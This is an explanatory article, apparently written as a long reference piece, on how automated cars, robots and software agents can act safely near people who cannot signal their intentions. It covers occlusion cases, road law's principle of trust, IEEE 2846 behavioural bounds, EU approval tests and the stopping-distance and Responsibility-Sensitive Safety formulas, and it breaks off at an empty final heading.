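# Safe behavior for AI agents around people who cannot signal their intentions

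## The problem of acting near people who cannot say what they intend

Automated vehicles, robots and software agents often have to act near people who cannot signal their intentions. An agent here is any machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions. A person cannot signal if, in the time available, they can neither tell the agent what they intend nor agree with it on who does what. Most research on the problem comes from automated driving and robotics, but it also arises in a different form when software agents edit records or send messages for someone.

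The standard case is a car driving past a row of parked vehicles. A child may be standing behind one of them, and the car has to choose a speed without being able to detect whether one is there. This case is common enough that Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has test scenarios for it. As *CarlaNCAP* (2025) describes them, parked vehicles hide a pedestrian who walks at 5 km/h into the path of a car travelling at 20 to 60 km/h, and one variant uses a child, who is shorter and so harder to perceive.

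On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign by an elementary school. She went forward and crossed the road fast through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. A driverless Waymo taxi was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25-mph school zone. It braked, hit her, and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published in March before the board had determined a probable cause.

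According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own peer-reviewed model, and the comparison covers only braking, taking the approach to the queue as given. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians about. That question is largely about the speed a car should choose while the person it might hit is still out of sight, which is harder to specify than how it should brake once that person appears.

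### What people normally signal with

Road users exchange few deliberate messages. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) describes 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, observed at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Drivers seldom honked or flashed their lights, and neither they nor the pedestrians made many hand gestures. Pedestrians who filled in a questionnaire after crossing said they had relied more on how the vehicle moved than on anything else the driver did.

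*Agreeing to Cross* (2017) found that pedestrians communicated their intention through some form of attention in more than 90% of crossings, mostly by looking towards the approaching vehicle. Nods and hand gestures appeared in 15% of cases. Looking is a weak signal because a car's camera records the same turn of the head whether a pedestrian is looking to communicate an intent or looking to see. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) points out that the term "eye contact" conflates the two.

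Drivers also communicate with each other mostly without explicit signals. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer cite a study in which drivers described their lane changes aloud. Explicit cues such as indicators made up only 13% of the communication the drivers reported, while movement accounted for 42% and context, such as the spacing of the traffic, for 45%.

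So people signal their intentions mainly by being visible and moving in ways others can read. The failures below are therefore more serious than being unable to wave or nod.

### How signalling fails

An obstacle can hide the person from the agent's sensors, a problem engineers call occlusion. The agent then cannot see any of the person's gestures, glances or movements, which is why the child behind the parked car is such a hard case.

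Other people are in plain view but cannot reliably signal what they will do. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that a two-year-old fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father, who says a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her. Waymo says the car would not have hit her. Either way, a toddler on the ground cannot indicate whether she will get up, stay put or crawl. An unconscious patient beside a lifting robot cannot signal either. A confused adult is harder to predict because he may answer a question clearly and then do something else.

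A person may also not know that there is anything to signal to. *Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a test of a vehicle with an external display in a space shared with pedestrians, without traffic lights or road markings. Many pedestrians noticed the vehicle only when it stopped, and in most cases they crossed even when the display was red. To the vehicle, someone who hasn't noticed it can look much like someone who has and expects it to yield. Other people notice the vehicle but are wrong about what it is. In one study that Lee and Domeyer summarise, a hidden driver operated a car that appeared to have nobody at the wheel, and only 30% of cyclists noticed the missing driver without prompting. The rest could have been trying to make eye contact with a driver they wrongly assumed was visible.

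People who can signal sometimes don't have time to. Lee and Domeyer describe another study in which 60% of encounters between drivers and pedestrians included a two-way exchange of cues, usually at the beginning, while later in the encounter only one side was still sending them. An encounter that begins a second before the paths cross is too short for this exchange. A driver who runs a red light is awake, visible and equipped with a horn, but that doesn't help anyone already entering the junction. Such violations are not rare: *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives a year's detector data from a junction in North Bethesda, Maryland, where one approach averaged 1.91 red-light violations between noon and 12:15.

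Finally, a person may have no way to communicate with the agent, even when there is plenty of time and nothing blocks the view. Suppose a software agent working for a billing department merges two customer accounts that look like duplicates. One belongs to a woman who has never heard of the agent and learns of the merge three weeks later, when a payment fails. The department is the agent's principal, the organization on whose behalf it acts. The woman is a third party, someone affected by the action who neither gave the instruction nor took part in the exchange.

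These failures can occur together. The girl in Santa Monica was hidden, and by the time she was visible there was no time to exchange signals. Better sensors help detect a person in poor light, but they would not help the account holder. More time would help her only if she also had a way to reply.

### Unknown wishes and unknown next moves

When a person cannot say what they intend, an agent may be uncertain about two different things. It may not know what the person will do next, meaning where they will be in a second or two, or what the person wants, meaning which outcomes they would accept.

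It can be clear what a person wants but not what she will do, or the reverse. The child behind the parked car wants to get across without being hit, and the only doubt is whether and when she will step out. The unconscious patient will almost certainly lie still for the next minute, but a robot can't tell whether she would agree to be turned over by a machine. The billing agent needs to work out whether the customer would object to the merge, and has little need to predict her next move, because the merge takes effect whatever she does that afternoon.

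In ordinary traffic, drivers' movements help show what they intend. When a car needs to change lanes in dense traffic, a driver behind has to open a space, and Shetty and colleagues treat uncertainty about that driver's cooperation as a distinct hazard. If the driver eases off, the merging car can infer that they are willing to let it in. That inference is impossible when a person cannot move, or when their movements carry no information about what they want.

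The two kinds of doubt also end differently. Doubt about a person's next move usually resolves within seconds, and physics limits how far she can move in that time. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced the driving model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), calculates that a standing pedestrian needs 50 centimetres of room if she accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at the same rate. An agent that changes a stranger's records can't calculate a similar limit on how much she might mind, and it may never find out that she did.

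### What communication would supply

The most obvious use of a message is to warn, whether a person calls out or a device does it for them. Shetty and colleagues propose roadside sensors that detect vehicles or pedestrians behind an obstruction and alert whoever is about to meet them. On a road with a 30-mph limit, they would place the sensor 56 metres before the point where the paths cross, to give a slow human driver time to stop.

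Communication also settles who goes first. *Agreeing to Cross* recorded pedestrians nodding and gesturing in response to something the driver had done, to thank the driver, acknowledge them or let them through. Whether a first signal led to a crossing depended partly on how the driver reacted and how soon the car would arrive. Rules and road markings can replace much of this negotiation. In the study of drivers and pedestrians that Lee and Domeyer cite, two-way signalling on the move was least frequent at zebra crossings and stop signs, where the priority was already clear.

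A person can correct an agent after it has misread them and acted on the mistake. For example, a man waiting for a bus waves on a car that has stopped to let him cross, or a patient says that the agent's grip hurts. The correction helps only if the agent can still change what it is doing.

Consent differs from all of these because it changes what the agent may do as well as what it knows. A patient who agrees to be lifted accepts a risk that the robot would otherwise have no right to impose on her. Better information cannot replace her agreement. A roadside sensor could have alerted the taxi in Santa Monica to a girl behind the Suburban, but no sensor can detect whether an unconscious patient would have agreed to be lifted.

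### Stopping distance

One piece of physics underlies nearly everything said about moving agents. A vehicle that discovers a danger travels some distance before it stands still:

$$d = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here *d* is the stopping distance in metres, *v* is the speed in metres per second when the danger becomes perceptible, and *a* is the deceleration under braking in metres per second squared. The response time, ρ (rho), is the delay in seconds between when the danger becomes perceptible and when the agent starts to act on it.

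During the response time *ρ*, the vehicle keeps its full speed *v* and covers a distance of *vρ*. It then brakes at a constant rate *a* and stops in *v/a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The first term is easy to forget, but it has to be included. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the RSS model, explains that a safety rule without the response time would require something no controller could do.

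The table uses *a* = 6 m/s². Its last column uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds instead of an automated car's half second. Shetty and colleagues treat 1.5 seconds as typical of a human driver, within a range from 0.7 to 2.5 seconds.

| Speed | Travelled before braking (ρ = 0.5 s) | Travelled while braking | Total | Total with ρ = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) | 4.2 m | 5.8 m | 10 m | 18 m |
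| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 23 m | 37 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so going from 30 to 50 km/h more than doubles the total stopping distance. At the point where the slower car stops, after 10 metres, the faster one is still doing about 45 km/h, because it covered most of that distance before it began braking.

The values of ρ and *a* are choices, but not arbitrary ones. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a hand-written driving rule for pedestrians who emerge from behind an obstacle, with a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of at most 8 m/s². Shetty and colleagues assume a maximum of 4 m/s², so 6 m/s² is halfway between the two. Their 56-metre sensor position comes from the same formula, with a speed of 30 mph, a reaction delay of 2.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s².

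The formula also runs backwards. Given the length of road that an agent can be sure is clear, it yields the highest speed from which the agent can still stop:

$$v = -a\rho + \sqrt{a^2\rho^2 + 2ad}$$

With 5 metres of clear road, a response time ρ of 0.5 s and braking *a* of 6 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is about 19 km/h. The rule in the *Data Flywheel* paper is more cautious and slows the car to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before the front bumper reaches the obstacle. From that speed, the car stops within 3 metres at the hardest braking allowed.

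None of this determines where the person will be. A pedestrian moving at Euro NCAP's speed of 5 km/h covers 0.7 metres in half a second, and one running at 2.8 m/s, the fastest speed in the *Data Flywheel* simulations, covers 1.4 metres. That can be enough to get from behind a parked car into the lane before the brakes take effect.

### The available strategies

An agent that cannot ask people what they intend has four broad strategies. It can bound a person's behavior by assuming limits on what they might do and acting so that everything within those limits stays safe. RSS does this for road users, and *OcclusionCBF* (2026) does it for moving obstacles that a robot cannot see, by computing everywhere they could have reached at each moment. It can predict the behavior, using position, gaze and past movement to estimate which moves are likely and how far to trust the estimate. It can influence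 the behavior, for example by slowing down early enough for a pedestrian to see that it is yielding. And it can keep its own action stoppable or reversible. For example, a car can always leave itself room to brake, and a billing agent can keep the old accounts after a merge so that someone can undo it.

Real systems mix these. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) always keeps a fallback of braking as hard as possible after one planning cycle. To check whether that would be enough, it has to bound where a vehicle hidden beyond the crest of a hill could be, and it slows down before the crest accordingly.

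## What an agent may assume about other people's behavior

The stopping formula gives the distance a car needs to stop, but whether that distance is enough depends on what the person in front of the car does. Any guarantee that an agent won't hit someone therefore holds only as long as people stay within certain limits on speed, acceleration and direction. A car that drives past a pedestrian at 50 km/h relies on her not jumping from the sidewalk into the road, even if no engineer wrote that assumption down.

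The most cautious assumption is that people may do anything physically possible. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) simulates a car passing three parked recreational vehicles on a narrow street. The simulation assumed a very slow reaction, black ice and pedestrians who run out as fast as sprinters. The car's calculated speed limit fell as low as 0.0064 m/s, or about 23 metres an hour, which is effectively a standstill.

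A useful agent cannot prepare for everything another person could physically do, so it needs a reasonable worst case, which is the most dangerous behavior it must be ready for. Setting this limit means accepting the risk of more dangerous behavior, and the person who decides to accept that risk is usually not the one who bears it.

### Duty of care and the principle of trust

Long before automated vehicles existed, road law had to settle what drivers may assume about other people's behavior. Drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which means they must drive as a reasonable person would, given the harm they could foresee. Section 3 of Germany's road traffic regulations (StVO) spells out part of this duty, for example by requiring drivers to be able to stop within the stretch of road they can see.

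Drivers may also rely on others to obey traffic law unless there are signs that they will not or cannot. Without this rule, called the principle of trust, nobody could drive through a green light at normal speed. Graubohm and colleagues write that a driver need not expect people on the sidewalk to dash into the road, but that in Germany this applies only to adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgment.

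Section 3(2a) sets a stricter rule for people whom drivers cannot trust in this way. The text published by Germany's justice ministry requires drivers to behave towards children, older people and people in need of help so that any danger to them is "excluded", in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. The rule covers all older people, whether or not they show signs of frailty. Taken literally, "excluded" would again limit the car to 23 metres an hour. But section 3(2) also forbids motorists to drive so slowly, without good reason, that they hold up traffic, so the rule can hardly mean that drivers must crawl past every child on a sidewalk.

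Austria has written the principle of trust into its StVO. The version on the legal database JUSLINE lists the exceptions: children, people with a visual impairment who carry a white cane or wear a yellow armband, people with an obvious physical impairment, and anyone whose conspicuous behavior shows that they cannot recognize the dangers of traffic or act accordingly. A driver can recognize all of these by sight, so a machine could in principle look for them too, although it may struggle to tell a short adult from a twelve-year-old.

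British courts ask what a reasonably careful driver would have done, rather than using such a list. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a 13-year-old girl who got off a school minibus and stepped out from behind it into the path of a car travelling at about 50 mph. The driver was at fault for not slowing down in case a child appeared, but the court held the girl equally responsible and halved her damages.

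Courts apply these rules to individual drivers after the event, but developers need numbers because, as Graubohm and colleagues point out, they choose the behavior of a whole fleet in advance.

### How IEEE 2846 bounds behavior

The main attempt to organize those numbers is the engineering association IEEE's *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (IEEE 2846-2022), which defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. An overview from IEEE (2022), presented three months before the standard was published, calls behavior reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

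The overview starts from seven common scenarios. The car follows another road user, drives beside one, drives between two, meets someone crossing, meets oncoming traffic, or negotiates an intersection where the other road users are either visible or hidden. The working group took each scenario in turn and described the road and who was on it. It then identified the quantities that govern each road user's motion, kept the ones relevant to safety, and put a bound on each of those. The quantities include speed, acceleration, braking, heading, how fast the heading changes, how far someone drifts sideways within their lane, and response time (here the other road user's rather than the agent's). For a pedestrian beside the car, one of the assumptions is

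$$v^{lat}(t) \le v^{lat}_{max}$$

where *v*<sup>lat</sup>(*t*) is the pedestrian's sideways speed at time *t* and *v*<sup>lat</sup><sub>max</sub> is the highest sideways speed the car has to be ready for. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is one of the models that take such bounds as inputs.

The standard does not set a value for *v*<sup>lat</sup><sub>max</sub>. The working group wanted a technology-neutral standard that allowed for regional differences in behavior, and its literature review shows how hard it would have been to agree on one value. Pedestrians averaged 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk without signals in one study, jaywalkers reached 4.6 m/s in another, and the fastest runner reached 12.4 m/s. A bound of 12.4 m/s would stall city traffic, while 1.5 m/s would not cover anyone who runs. Because the choice is left open, two manufacturers can consider the same list of assumptions and build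 cars that behave very differently around the same pedestrian.

Two later documents supplement the standard. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321-2024, published in 2025) gives guidance on choosing the values. A developer first identifies the scenario and the relevant road users, then selects values for that context and updates them as the scene changes. The developer validates the values by running the safety model with them and checking its output against performance objectives. The other document is an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, which the working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, lists as complete but awaiting publication. The amendment's stated scope is still a minimum set of assumptions for a set of scenarios, and it still excludes errors of perception and prediction, so a car that mistakes a child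 for a mailbox can satisfy every assumption and still hit the child.

### Taking a bound from recorded traffic

One way to set bounds on other people's behavior is to measure it. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, covering 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their program treated each car in turn as the automated one, searched for four scenarios based on the IEEE standard, and recorded how the road users around the car moved. They used the highest value in each scenario as the bound.

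Across 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing the road without a crosswalk, the highest speed was 8.24 m/s (30 km/h). In 4,416 cases of pedestrians alongside the car, none moved sideways faster than 0.22 m/s. The speed a car assumes for a person near the road therefore differs almost fortyfold depending on how it classifies the scenario. The lower figure is partly circular because that scenario covers people whose paths are not expected to meet the car's, so it is little help in predicting whether someone is about to step off the sidewalk.

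The reliability of an observed maximum depends on the sample. Some of the pedestrian bounds rest on two or three cases, as Certad and colleagues acknowledge, and weekday recordings on a campus are unlikely to include many five-year-olds. A longer recording can raise a maximum but never lower it, and a single tracking error can also raise it.

A designer could avoid that last problem by setting the bound at a percentile, for example the speed that 99% of crossing pedestrians stay below. In this dataset that would leave out the fastest 15 or so crossings, which were made by the people who ran. If one pedestrian in two hundred is a running child, a 99th-percentile bound can exclude every such child and still describe pedestrians in general accurately. A fleet that meets a million crossing pedestrians a year would meet about 10,000 who exceed the bound.

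### The pedestrian in the European tests

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian is faster and the vehicle can no longer avoid the collision, it may switch to reducing the harm, provided the manufacturer can show that this is safer. If an obstacle hid the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to cut its impact speed by 20 km/h. The track tests also use a pedestrian target moving at 5 km/h, including with objects such as a ball or a shopping bag nearby.

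Even young children can run at twice that speed, as Graubohm and colleagues note. To see how much this matters, suppose that someone in plain view, 3 metres from the car's path, sets off towards it. If the car is far enough away, it can stop. If it is very close, its front gets past before the person arrives. At some speeds there is a gap between these distances in which the car can do neither. If the person needs *t* seconds to cover the 3 metres, the front gets past first from any distance below *vt*, and the car can stop from any distance above *vρ* + *v*²/(2*a*). There is no gap as long as

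$$v \le 2a(t - \rho)$$

The table uses the same braking (*a* = 6 m/s²) and response time (ρ = 0.5 s) as the earlier one for stopping distances.

| Assumed speed of the person | Time to cover 3 m | Highest car speed without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 m/s (fastest sideways movement alongside a car, Certad and colleagues) | 13.6 s | No practical limit |
| 5 km/h (EU test) | 2.2 s | 72 km/h |
| 10 km/h (running child) | 1.1 s | 25 km/h |
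| 30 km/h (fastest crossing, Certad and colleagues) | 0.4 s | None; the car must already be standing |

Doubling the assumed speed from a walk to a child's run cuts the car's maximum safe speed from well above the usual urban limit to half that limit. At 50 km/h, the car would pass the test with the walking target, but if a running child were between 15 and 23 metres away, it could neither stop in time nor get past first.

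The regulation writes 5 km/h into its test but does not treat it as the limit of what children do. It requires manufacturers to generate further critical scenarios, with values that "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases". This requirement is also an argument against relying on a recorded maximum, though it leaves manufacturers to choose and justify the values.

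The EU amended the regulation in March 2026 and left the 5 km/h figures unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without a driver. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users in, entering or crossing its path ahead. This requirement doesn't specify a pedestrian speed, but the manufacturer still makes an assumption when it specifies the safety distance and the smallest person the car can detect.

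### The careful and competent driver

UN and UK rules compare an automated vehicle with a good human driver but don't specify what the vehicle should assume about other people's behavior.

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a driverless system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". They are not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, countries that are party to the underlying agreement have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

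In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten safety principles based on that standard, including that vehicles should respond proactively to hazards and be considerate around children. The consultation ran until September 9, and the final statement is due before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

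The careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The standard is otherwise loose, and according to *Automated vehicles*, an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition. The same paper reports that the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. A proposal for the UN rules, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, without presuming that any approach is better than another.

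An agent that matches human drivers will also take the risks they habitually take. Graubohm and colleagues observe, for example, that even prudent drivers usually don't slow to a crawl beside parked vehicles in case a child is hidden there.

### Two people at the curb

Suppose an adult stands at the curb looking at her phone, a metre from the path of an approaching car. Even if the car assumes she moves no faster than the EU's test pedestrian, she could be in front of it in 0.7 seconds, so the formula above gives a speed limit of about 10 km/h. If cars kept to that limit near everyone standing at a curb, city traffic would barely move.

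The principle of trust, which lets drivers go faster, probably covers a pedestrian looking at her phone beside the road. She is inattentive but can still recognize the dangers of traffic, so neither the Austrian exception nor the German one for impaired judgment fits her well. The kinematic bounds don't help much either, because they don't include attention. The car can ignore her if it classes her as standing beside the road, but it has to slow sharply if it classes her as about to cross. A careful driver would do something in between, such as easing off and getting ready to brake. That seems right, though the benchmark doesn't specify how much to ease off.

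If a five-year-old holding a ball is standing 3 metres from the car's path, the law is much clearer. No driver may rely on the principle of trust with a child that age, and German drivers must slow down and be ready to brake. The bounds are less satisfactory. IEEE 2846 divides road users into pedestrians, cyclists, other vulnerable road users and vehicles, so a child gets the same bound as an adult unless the developer decides otherwise. The EU test may include the ball, but its pedestrian still crosses at walking pace.

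A careful driver knows that if the ball rolls into the road, the child may run after it. This is a good reason to assume a speed of 10 km/h for this child rather than 5, and the formula then limits the car to 25 km/h. If the child is only a metre away, the formula allows no speed, and the car has to move over or stop.

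## How Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets distances and responses

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at Mobileye published in 2017 and revised in 2018, turns assumptions, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, into distances that an automated car should keep. It also defines the proper response, meaning the braking or steering limits that road users must obey once a distance has become unsafe. A car can apply these rules without any message from the people around it.

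### Absolute safety and proof by mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from a car in the middle lane of a highway, with other cars close on all four sides. If the car on the left swerves into it, the middle car has no room to escape. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it, and no such action exists in this position. An automated car can avoid this position only by staying off highways with more than two lanes.

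Developers who cannot rule out accidents might try to show by test driving that accidents are rare enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human death rate at one per million hours of driving (10⁻⁶ per hour) and think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer (10⁻⁹ per hour). Showing that would take around 10⁹ hours, or thirty billion miles. To see why a shorter test won't do, take a car that kills someone once in 10⁸ hours on average, which is ten times too often. The chance that it completes 10⁸ test hours without a death is

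$$(1-10^{-8})^{10^8} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

So more than a third of the time, its test record would look the same as that of a car that never kills anyone. The count also starts again with every change to the driving software, because the changed car gets into different situations and other drivers react to it differently. Simulation doesn't solve this, because a simulator may predict accidents accurately for one version of the software and still miss an odd maneuver in the next version that confuses human drivers.

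The argument depends heavily on the thousandfold target. A developer needs about three million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate above. At the same average speed, that is 90 million miles, which a thousand cars driving 250 miles a day would cover in a year. Developers can therefore use mileage to show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, but not to establish a rate of one death per billion hours, let alone for each software release.

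RSS covers only the car's decisions, so developers still need statistics to validate its perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this with recorded data and estimate that about 10⁵ hours would be enough, given their way of combining sensors. Developers can reuse the recordings because what the sensors detect depends little on how the car drives.

### The five rules

The 2017 version of RSS formalized four common-sense rules, and the revision added a fifth. Slightly reworded from Mobileye's current list, they are:

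1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you change lanes.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their formal model to be sound and useful. It is sound if common sense agrees whenever the model clears the car of responsibility for a crash. It is useful if a car can follow it without holding up normal traffic. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a model that always held the automated car responsible would be sound but not useful, because no car could follow it in normal traffic.

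The rules are imprecise when stated in words. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated them into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and found two readings of the first rule. It could require a car to ensure that it never hits the car in front. No single action can ensure that over a long drive, so the car would be breaking the rule most of the time. Or it could require the car only to refrain from deliberately causing such a collision, which is much easier to satisfy. The paper leaves out rules 4 and 5 as too vague to translate. The RSS equations resolve the ambiguity in the first rule by replacing "don't hit" with a distance that a car can check at any moment.

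### The distance to the car in front

Two cars drive in the same lane, the rear one at speed *v<sub>r</sub>* and the front one at speed *v<sub>f</sub>*. The front car suddenly brakes at *a*<sub>max,brake</sub>, the hardest braking that the rear car has to be ready for. It stops after a distance of *v<sub>f</sub>*²/(2*a*<sub>max,brake</sub>).

The rear car does not react during its response time ρ. In the worst case it happens to be speeding up at that moment, at its maximum acceleration *a*<sub>acc</sub>. It then covers *v<sub>r</sub>*ρ + ½*a*<sub>acc</sub>ρ² before it brakes, and by the end of the response time it is travelling at *v<sub>r</sub>* + ρ*a*<sub>acc</sub>. From that speed it brakes at *a*<sub>min,brake</sub>, the least braking it commits itself to, until it stops. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

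$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{acc})^2}{2a_{min,brake}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{max,brake}}\right)$$

The floor at zero matters when the front car is much faster, since the rest of the formula then gives a negative number.

The table applies the formula to two cars at 50 km/h, with *a*<sub>acc</sub> = 2, *a*<sub>min,brake</sub> = 4 and *a*<sub>max,brake</sub> = 8 m/s². The introductory paper *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives these three values and the 0.3-second response time as an example.

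| Response time ρ | Rear car before braking | Rear car while braking | Front car's stopping distance | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4.3 m | 26.2 m | 12.1 m | 18 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.2 m | 27.7 m | 12.1 m | 23 m |
| 1 s | 14.9 m | 31.6 m | 12.1 m | 34 m |

Raising the response time ρ from half a second to a full second adds more than 11 metres to the gap. About a third of that comes from the rear car's higher speed when it starts to brake. The assumed braking rate matters even more. If the rear car also had to brake at 8 m/s², the gap at ρ = 0.5 s would fall from 23 metres to 9.

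The formula compares only the cars' final positions. That is enough as long as *a*<sub>min,brake</sub> is smaller than *a*<sub>max,brake</sub>, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or once the rear car has stopped. But this condition may not hold, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher *a*<sub>min,brake</sub> for automated cars, which brake better than typical human drivers, and a car with good brakes may follow one with poor brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) showed in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula can then miss a collision partway through braking.

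For example, if the braking values above are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a required gap of zero at 50 km/h and ρ = 0.5 s. But during the response time the front car slows while the rear car speeds up, and the gap shrinks by 0.75 metres. The rear car is then 3 m/s faster and gains another 1.1 metres before its harder braking brings it down to the front car's speed. If the gap is less than 1.9 metres, the cars collide, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues added a second expression for this case and take the larger of the two distances.

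Oncoming cars need a longer gap because both have to stop within it. With a response time ρ of 0.5 s and both cars braking at 4 m/s², two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 50 km/h, need 70 metres. RSS allows the car in its proper lane to brake more gently than the one on the wrong side of the road.

### The distance to the side

Cars driving side by side need a sideways distance, and RSS derives it in a similar way. Each car may accelerate sideways towards the other during the response time, and then has to cancel its sideways speed. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the speed at which car *i* is drifting towards the other, the distance is

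$$d_{lat} = \mu + s_1 + s_2, \qquad s_i = \frac{v_i + v_{i,\rho}}{2}\,\rho + \frac{v_{i,\rho}^2}{2a_{lat,brake}}$$

where *v<sub>i,ρ</sub>* = *v<sub>i</sub>* + ρ*a*<sub>lat,acc</sub> is the car's drift at the end of the response time, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is how far it moves sideways in total. The small margin μ is there because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

For example, with ρ = 0.5 s, sideways acceleration and braking of 1 m/s², and a margin of 10 centimetres, two cars driving exactly parallel need 0.6 metres between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 2.1 metres.

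### Dangerous situations and the proper response

A situation counts as dangerous only if both the lengthwise and the sideways distance are too short. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no lengthwise gap, and cars in a queue have no sideways gap, but neither arrangement is dangerous in itself.

How the cars must respond depends on which distance was still safe just before the danger began. If a car has come too close to the one in front of it in the same lane, it may accelerate at no more than *a*<sub>acc</sub> during the response time, and must then brake at *a*<sub>min,brake</sub> or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than *a*<sub>max,brake</sub>. If two cars were side by side and one has drifted over, both must stop moving towards each other, but neither has to brake in its lane.

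RSS requires a car to respond when another driver cuts in too closely, even though only the other driver has broken the rules. In the 2017 version, the car behind has to brake at a set minimum rate once its response time is over. The fifth rule can also require it to swerve. In Mobileye's example, an object suddenly appears in the car's path and the car has to veer into the next lane, even across lane markings, if it can do so without causing another collision. These requirements are the same whether the other driver was reckless, ill or hadn't seen the car.

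### Right of way

Cars at a junction are on different routes, so "in front" and "beside" no longer have their usual meanings. If RSS treated a car on a side road as approaching sideways at high speed, everyone on the main road would have to slow down for it. RSS therefore gives one route priority and calls the distance safe in any of three cases: the car without priority can still stop before it reaches the other route; the car behind can still stop if the car further ahead brakes hard; or the two cars cannot be at the crossing point at the same time.

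A car with priority can drive normally while the other car can still stop, but priority doesn't entitle it to hit anyone. If a car is stuck in an intersection after its light has turned red, a car approaching on green has to brake if it has room to stop. It also has to brake for a driver who runs a red light, as long as it is far enough away to stop when the violation begins. If it is too close, the driver who ran the light is responsible.

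Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that four cars at a crossing could all obey "given, not taken" by waiting forever, so they add an obligation on the group as a whole to give someone the right of way. Their first attempt at formalizing the rule also implied, absurdly, that a car sliding on a wet road had a duty to make everyone else give way because it could not stop, even though it cannot control what others do. They rewrote the rule so that a car without the right of way must not proceed.

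A car often can't tell which route another driver will take, for example whether someone approaching a junction will turn or go straight on. Under RSS, the car checks every possible route instead of predicting one, and follows the proper response that results. This protects it against a driver who doesn't indicate, but the car sometimes slows for a turn that the driver never meant to make.

### Why the rules prevent collisions

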